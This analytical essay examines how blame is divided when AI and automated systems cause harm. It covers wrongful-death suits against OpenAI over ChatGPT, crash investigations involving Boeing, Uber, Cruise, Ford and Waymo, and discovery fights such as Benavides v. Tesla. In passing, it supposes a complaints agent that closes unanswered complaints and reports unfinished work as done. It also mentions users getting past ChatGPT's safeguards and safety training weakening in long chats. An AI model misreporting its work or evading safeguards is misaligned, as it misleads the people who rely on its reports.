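The claim about testing rests on press reports, so it is harder to check than the claims about the Model Spec, whose dated versions anyone can compare. The Raines' lawyers also write that the rushed Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, so their claim that OpenAI abandoned its refusal rule needs qualifying. OpenAI may have told the model to keep talking while still refusing certain requests.

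Another month of testing would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test conversations of several turns. The Raines' lawyers infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests about self-harm. In conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5%. The two tests may have used different questions, so length may not explain the whole gap, and test conversations are not a sample of real ones. Still, a perfect score on single questions was poor evidence of how the model would behave when people talked to it for hours.

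### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. The company said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

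OpenAI also argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT. Gizmodo reports that the company cited rules that require a parent's permission and forbid users to use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI as attributing the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence seems hard to apply to text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

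Misuse is probably OpenAI's weakest factual argument, because OpenAI had built safeguards for people in this situation and so could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. The argument that the user bypassed those safeguards is stronger than the argument that the user broke the terms of use, because disguising a request makes the danger harder to recognise. The Raines reply that OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions", which would have made disguise easy.

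The more than 100 referrals are relevant but need context. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines alleged that OpenAI's system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The two sides may partly be counting the same replies, since a message that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. A reply that gave a helpline and then a dangerous answer would support both sides' claims.

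OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. According to a passage the Raines' lawyers quote, ChatGPT might point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but much later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

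This statement weakens the argument from referrals because, by OpenAI's own account, a very bad reply can follow a hundred good ones. It also weakens the argument from misuse, because safeguards that fail as a conversation gets longer can fail without anyone bypassing them. It does not show that the safeguards failed this way in Adam's conversations, or when OpenAI learned of the problem. The date matters for the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users, and the family's lawyers acknowledge that the company may have found out before the launch or in the months after it.

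### The coordinated cases and later suits

In California, the plaintiffs in seven other cases against OpenAI asked to have their cases coordinated with *Raine*. Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve cases by 3 February, the date of San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

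The order paused every case until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and the Raines, who had sued first, had the most to lose from one. Coordinating the cases lets one judge hear the shared evidence about GPT-4o's design, but each family must still prove what happened in its own case. By December 2026, no court appears to have set a trial date or ruled on the cause.

The son's estate is also suing OpenAI in federal court, and the company failed to stop the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The estates of the victim and of the man who killed her therefore both blame the chatbot. His estate has a particular interest in doing so, since the obvious alternative is that he was responsible.

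Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI is contesting an idea that was central to Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, but that ruling does not bind other judges.

Newer plaintiffs have adapted to the defence based on earlier risk factors. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. They say he had no history of mental illness. They also say he used ChatGPT only lightly for nearly three years, until questions about Stoic philosophy led to conversations about whether life was worth living. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says that police named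 these conversations as a contributing factor. If so, the police may have ruled out some other causes, but their investigation cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. The family also alleges that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI did not alert anyone.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a Californian with bipolar disorder, who survived. He alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. OpenAI can cite a plaintiff's history of illness as another cause of the harm, but the plaintiff can also cite it to argue that the product should have recognised the danger.

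### Wan and the Model Spec

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop her medication without a doctor's approval and advised her to hide the change from her doctor. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Their lawyers use the Model Spec differently from the Raines' lawyers. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that the Model Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to make such a rule and should have made one for medical advice.

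This is a good way to identify a safer design, but a model may not follow a written rule, particularly in long conversations. A ban on all medical advice would also deprive many people of help, since OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. A narrower ban on planning how to stop prescribed medicine would deprive them of much less.

The medical cause is also uncertain. International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication. To show that the chatbot was responsible, the parents must prove that stopping the medication contributed to her death and that she would not have stopped it this way without ChatGPT's plan. The chats may be strong evidence on the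 second point because they should show who first proposed the plan and how she responded.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. This response does not address whether the model was defective when she used it, though it may reassure current users.

### What the chats and a replay could prove

A complete chat history can show what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered, and whether the answers got worse as the conversation got longer. It can also supply context that selective quotation leaves out. OpenAI says the Raines' excerpts need more context and has filed the chats under seal, so outsiders cannot judge which side quoted them more fairly.

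But the chat history contains only what the user typed. It omits conversations with parents and friends, and it cannot show whether the user would have confided in them without the chatbot. OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts apparently also comes from what he told ChatGPT. His statements deserve weight, but they could be checked against medical records or the accounts of people who knew him.

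An investigator could gather a good deal more evidence by rerunning the same version of GPT-4o. They could stop the conversation just before a harmful reply, generate several hundred new replies and count how many are dangerous. Repeating the test with most of the earlier conversation removed would show whether length had weakened the safeguards. Removing only the messages in which the user allegedly evaded the safeguards would test the misuse defence. Running the same conversation under the older refusal rule would show whether the change to the Model Spec affected the replies.

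The investigator would also need the memories that ChatGPT had stored about the user and the instructions in force that day. OpenAI would have to supply the model, because it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Even a perfect replay would only show what the chatbot was likely to say. Once a new reply differs from the original, nobody knows what the user would have written or done next.

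### Why base rates matter

OpenAI's 2025 data, as reported by Hindustan Times, show that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot says to them, so a death after such conversations does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. City AM's *OpenAI’s safety upgrade offers an illusion of care* asks whether people fall into crisis because of AI or turn to it when they are already in one.

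Answering it requires a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used a safer version. If *r*₁ is the death rate among users and *r*₀ the rate in the comparison group, the excess share of deaths among users is:

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

Suppose the death rates were 120 and 100 per million. The excess would be 20 deaths out of 120, or one-sixth, but no one could tell from the figures which deaths those were. If the chatbot had also prevented some deaths, it would have caused more than 20. If it had prevented as many as it caused, there would be no excess, so evidence that ChatGPT helps most distressed users would not refute a particular family's claim.

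The Raines allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI relaxed its rules on 12 February. The change may have drawn him in, or he may have talked more because he was getting worse. OpenAI could test this by comparing users in similar distress before and after the change. A sudden rise in long conversations about self-harm across many accounts would support the family's explanation, if nothing else in the product changed that week. A rise in only a few accounts would weaken it.

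OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. This suggests that OpenAI could make a safer model by the time it built GPT-5, but not necessarily while Adam was using GPT-4o. Under the risk-benefit test in California's strict liability law, the Raines need not prove that a safer design was feasible then. If they show that the design caused the harm, OpenAI has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the feasibility of a safer design is one factor in that comparison. The GPT-5 figures also do not measure what happened to users after they received the answers.

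### Legal cause and scientific cause

A scientist would ask whether the death would probably have happened without the chatbot, or how much the chatbot raises the risk across many people. A California jury would instead decide whether a defect or careless act was a substantial factor in the death, meaning more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could therefore have helped cause his death without excusing OpenAI, and a person's vulnerability is not in itself a defence.

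Whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate and whether it caused a particular death can have different answers. If a study found that a chatbot raised the suicide rate by 20%, that would be an important public health finding, but on those numbers alone, any given death would probably have happened anyway. A family's lawyers would need evidence from the conversations to show that theirs was different. A jury could also find OpenAI liable based on one very bad conversation, even if ChatGPT lowered the suicide rate overall.

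California reduces damages by the injured person's share of fault. Jurors who accepted part of the misuse defence would therefore have to decide how much care to expect from a 16-year-old in distress, which scientific evidence cannot settle, and express his share of the fault as a percentage.

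## How have investigators divided blame between people, makers and automation?

Transport investigators were weighing a person's conduct against a machine's design long before jurors had to do so in cases about chatbots. Their final reports often appear years after the first press statements, so readers can compare the two to see how accurate the early explanations were.

### The moral crumple zone

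A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation instead, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and the operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and the substitute the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

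Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame exceeded their share of the control, though she doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. Her argument is hard to test, because almost everyone who works with automation shares control with it. Researchers can check whether the first account focused on the operator, and whether later evidence shifted much of the responsibility to someone else.

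She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s whose software errors gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians largely escaped blame. They had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press covered the story, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident becomes public immediately and the machine was visibly malfunctioning.

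### Boeing's 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that Boeing added to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots countered it.

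When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings in November 2018, Boeing emphasized Lion Air's maintenance in its statement and asked whether the pilots had followed the existing procedure of switching off the motor that adjusts the tail. A different crew had done so the day before the crash, in the same aircraft with the same fault, and had landed safely. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the statement. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accepted that false sensor readings had triggered MCAS in both crashes, but he later said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures.

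Indonesia's final report, published a year after the crash, listed nine contributing factors. These included a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and weak coordination between the pilots, so Boeing's early points had some merit. But the list began with Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and it also included MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its absence from the manuals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, had found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions left out the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

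In September 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's lack of openness and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

The investigating bodies disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but objected that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures they had. French investigators also thought the report neglected the crew's performance. Ethiopia's investigators suspected an electrical fault dating from production had disabled the sensor, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had hit it. Boeing is a major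 American exporter and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state, so both countries had a stake in the findings.

The American objection is partly fair. The crew did switch off the motor, but they were flying so fast that the manual wheel was probably too stiff to turn, and they switched the motor back on. The fact that a crew could have recovered does not mean Boeing was entitled to expect it, given the NTSB's own findings on the simulator tests.

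### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

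Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report described failures in the car. Elish notes that Uber's software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever that software was driving. The board's final report, in November 2019, found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also found that Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one and seldom checked whether operators were watching the road.

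Even so, the board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of protection against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's light oversight as contributing factors.

In March 2019, eight months before that report, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

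The conviction and the board's findings are compatible, because a person can be careless inside a badly run programme. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although she had no say over the braking settings, the staffing or the software. Her case is close to what Elish describes, even though the police chief was roughly right about the immediate cause.

### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

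Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over toward the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first public account focused on the hit-and-run driver, who had caused the initial collision. The account left out the dragging, and the video Cruise showed journalists ended before it. Cruise said it played the full video for regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

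Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, but nobody pointed it out. Cruise had planned to rely on the video to show it, and a poor internet connection apparently interrupted the video. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. Engineers who assisted the firm found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

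This diagnosis was partisan, since Cruise had commissioned it, but it was harsh and contained facts that hurt the company. Cruise could accept the criticism more easily because most of the leaders it targeted had gone. The chief executive had already resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine other executives. OpenAI had similarly withdrawn the models whose training it blamed. A finding of incompetence is also safer for a company than one of deceit. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine. That admission makes the finding on intent look generous.

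### Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise steers a Ford and controls its speed on certain highways. The driver can take their hands off the wheel but is supposed to keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The crashes killed one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the San Antonio driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in the last five seconds before the crash. He mostly looked at the screen that would have shown his directions to a charging station. These gaze data came from the car's driver-monitoring module, yet the system had classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The data also contradict Ford's notes of a later conversation, which record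 that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He had told police that he had seen "a black thing".

The monitor missed this because Ford had defined distraction as looking away for five unbroken seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. If investigators had received only the monitor's result, they might well have cleared the driver. They needed Ford and the monitor's supplier to retrieve and decrypt the underlying data, using a tool that is not on sale.

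The car was also poorly equipped to avoid a stopped vehicle at that speed. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the sensors might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a vehicle and cause the car to brake in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit, although hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. Emergency braking was on, but Ford told the board that it would not expect the current systems to react in such conditions. Avoiding the stopped car therefore depended on the driver, and the monitor was failing to keep the driver alert.

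How much the car detected in the San Antonio crash is uncertain because the module that should have saved its sensor readings and camera images recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason. No federal rule requires such a recording. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month from the NTSB.

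The board reported in March 2026, about two years after the crashes. It found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond, because the driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. The car's inability to detect the stopped vehicle contributed. That vehicle's driver had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. In Philadelphia, the board blamed alcohol and probable phone use by a driver who was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. It added that Ford had let drivers use the system at such speeds. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending when the board published its findings.

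As in Tempe, the board named a driver's failure as the probable cause of each crash. But all six of its new recommendations went to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Readers who see only the probable cause will overestimate how much of the problem the board attributes to drivers.

### Waymo and the school buses

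Waymo develops and runs its robotaxis, so it has no customer or driver to blame. In September 2025, one of the robotaxis passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month after seeing a media report.

Waymo blamed its own software in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the kind of report carmakers must file with NHTSA when they recall a product. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo said it had corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

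This admission was unusually specific, since Waymo named two of its design goals that conflicted and the update that exposed the conflict. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and its lawyer wrote that five of them came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Those five do not prove that the repair failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

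An incident on 12 January 2026 is better evidence of a wider problem. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while pupils were boarding, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This failure differed from the one in the recall, so even a perfect repair of that fault might not have prevented it.

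Two days after the NTSB published these preliminary facts, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The board still has not determined the cause. The headline suggests that a moral crumple zone can form even around a worker more than a thousand miles from the car. The worker's answer was wrong, but the board has yet to explain what the worker could see or why Waymo's design let a single reply send the car past a bus it had already stopped for.

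Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The claim is plausible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, but a rate can't be calculated from one bus stop. In its recall filing, Waymo mentioned reviewing rates for human drivers but gave no figures.

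The NTSB has since added a March incident to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the company said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This does not rule out further incidents, because the first known case in Waymo's own recall filing did not lead to a citation either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

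### How the first accounts held up

| Case | First account | Later account | Evidence that changed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air | Boeing: maintenance, and perhaps the pilots | Indonesian investigators: design and missing information, as well as maintenance and crew | Flight recorders, design records | 12 months |
| Ethiopian Airlines | Boeing: MCAS, and pilots who did not fully follow procedures | Ethiopia: MCAS. NTSB: MCAS and the crew | Flight recorders, certification records | 45 months, with the dispute unresolved |
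| Uber, Tempe | Police: probably not Uber, perhaps the driver | NTSB: the driver, with Uber's safety culture contributing | Software data, staffing and supervision records | 20 months |
| Cruise | Cruise: the hit-and-run driver | Quinn Emanuel: also the car's pull-over and Cruise's leadership | Full video, internal messages | 22 days to the suspension, under four months to the report |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | Driver: he was paying attention | NTSB: distraction and overreliance, with the car's limits contributing | Gaze data | 25 months |
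| Waymo | Waymo: a software fault, now repaired | Still open | Later incidents, bus cameras | 11 months from recall to new inquiry |

The San Antonio driver's account was wrong. The companies' first accounts were mostly incomplete, describing real causes but stopping where it suited the company. Boeing was right that another crew had coped with the fault, and Cruise was right about the hit-and-run driver. Waymo probably found a software fault but treated the problem as solved too soon. Fact-checking the companies' statements would therefore have caught little. Asking Boeing what had pushed the nose down, and Cruise what its car did after it stopped, would have been more useful.

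The cases support only part of Elish's idea. In Tempe and San Antonio, investigators confirmed that the person at the wheel had failed to watch the road, so an operator who is blamed early may in fact be at fault. The early accounts tended to leave out how the company had made that failure more likely or more dangerous.

These cases are a selected sample, like the developers' published postmortems, so they can't show how often first accounts are wrong. The later accounts may also be wrong, as the dispute over the Ethiopian crash shows.

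A fairer estimate would need a random sample of crashes. NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, so researchers could draw a few hundred of those reports and compare each company's first description with what investigators later found. They would still miss crashes the manufacturer never heard about, and Ford learned of its two fatal crashes only from a forum post and a call from the NTSB.

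## How well do courts and discovery establish the cause?

The NTSB, a federal agency, got the gaze data in the BlueCruise case with Ford's help. Most people and firms harmed by an AI system have no such agency investigating their case. In the United States, their main way to get a company's records is to sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence.

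### From the duty to preserve to the verdict

If the energy supplier sues the developer of its complaints agent in a US federal court, and the developer blames the 95% target, each side needs records that the other holds.

The duty to preserve evidence starts as soon as a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. Both firms must then stop routinely deleting relevant logs, and the developer should probably keep the version of the model that the supplier used. If a party carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, the judge may order steps to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling jurors to assume that they were unfavourable to that party.

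Next, each side can request documents from the other, and the federal rules let it test or sample electronic information as well as read it. The supplier could therefore ask to run the old model, though a judge might refuse to order thousands of replays because requests must be proportionate to what is at stake. In depositions, witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before the trial. A company must send someone prepared to answer on the topics its opponent lists, so it can't simply reply that the right engineer has left. Each side's hired experts then write reports that give their opinions, the data behind those opinions and how much the experts are paid.

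| Step | What it could reveal about the model | What it could reveal about the deployer's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Nothing yet, but it keeps a replay possible | Nothing yet, but it keeps the original target and instructions |
| Document requests | Reward design, test results, similar reports from other customers | Bonuses for closed complaints, warnings from staff |
| Depositions | Whether engineers had seen the model report unfinished work as done | What happened to staff who missed the target |
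| Expert reports | How often the act recurs, with this model and with others | Whether the act stops without the target |
| Trial | Whether the developer's explanation holds up under cross-examination | Whether the managers' explanation does |

A protective order limits who may read sensitive material, often to lawyers and experts. This makes it easier for a judge to order a developer to disclose its reward design, but the public may never see the design. Most cases then settle, or end when a judge rules that no reasonable jury could find for one side.

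### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

At 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

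Angulo and her family first sued McGee, who settled. They then sued Tesla, claiming that the car had failed to alert McGee to the couple and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot work on a road it was not designed for. Tesla said McGee was entirely to blame.

The best record of the crash was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the impact, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the servers too.

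About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

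Tesla said for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the two units back from the Highway Patrol and enlisted the hacker greentheonly. Tesla proposed powering up the computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, and a forensic engineer for the plaintiffs later testified that this could start software updates and put the snapshot at risk. That October, the hacker worked from a copy and found the key data in a few minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

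Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony about deletion, unless a second copy survived. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but she made it pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car never warned him that the road was ending. Both could be right, because an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road much earlier,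 while a warning 1.9 seconds before impact might have come too late for a man reaching for his phone. The snapshot could not show whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot to be available on that road at all.

### The verdict and the appeal

Before the *Benavides* trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, so jurors may have sympathised more with the people suing, whatever they thought of the software.

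In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for less than a day and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. These amounts imply total losses of about $129 million. With $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

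In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) had argued that Florida law limits them to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. If so, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million, and each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla would add about $5 million to the total it owes.

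In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence both that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

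Tesla also argues that evidence about the missing data prejudiced the jury. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the 33% partly reflects what jurors thought of Tesla's conduct after the crash, which cannot have caused it.

### Twenty million chats

Courts can also make a developer keep and hand over records on a much larger scale. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted chat logs to study how ChatGPT used news content and how often it attributed made-up text to the Times. OpenAI called a preservation order disproportionate and contrary to its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order anyway in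 May 2025.

Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI wanted to search this sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that proposal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). If only the developer can search the sample, its opponent cannot check what the search missed. With the full sample, experts can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A behaviour that occurs in one chat out of 100,000 should appear about 200 times.

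Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and another 88 million chat logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted text. In a dispute over misconduct, logs from before and after a safeguard was added could help show what the model did without it. Unlike chat logs, a journal might show what executives knew or wanted.

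OpenAI objected that disclosure would invade its users' privacy. Those users are not parties to the case, and a long chat about an illness or a divorce might identify someone even without a name. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein held that Wang had balanced these interests adequately, because she had limited the sample, OpenAI had removed identifying details and a protective order was in place. The energy supplier would need other firms' logs to prove that the agent had also closed unanswered complaints there, so it would meet the same objection.

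### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, but the EU's revised product liability directive narrows the gap. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant by showing that it needs the evidence to answer the claim. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

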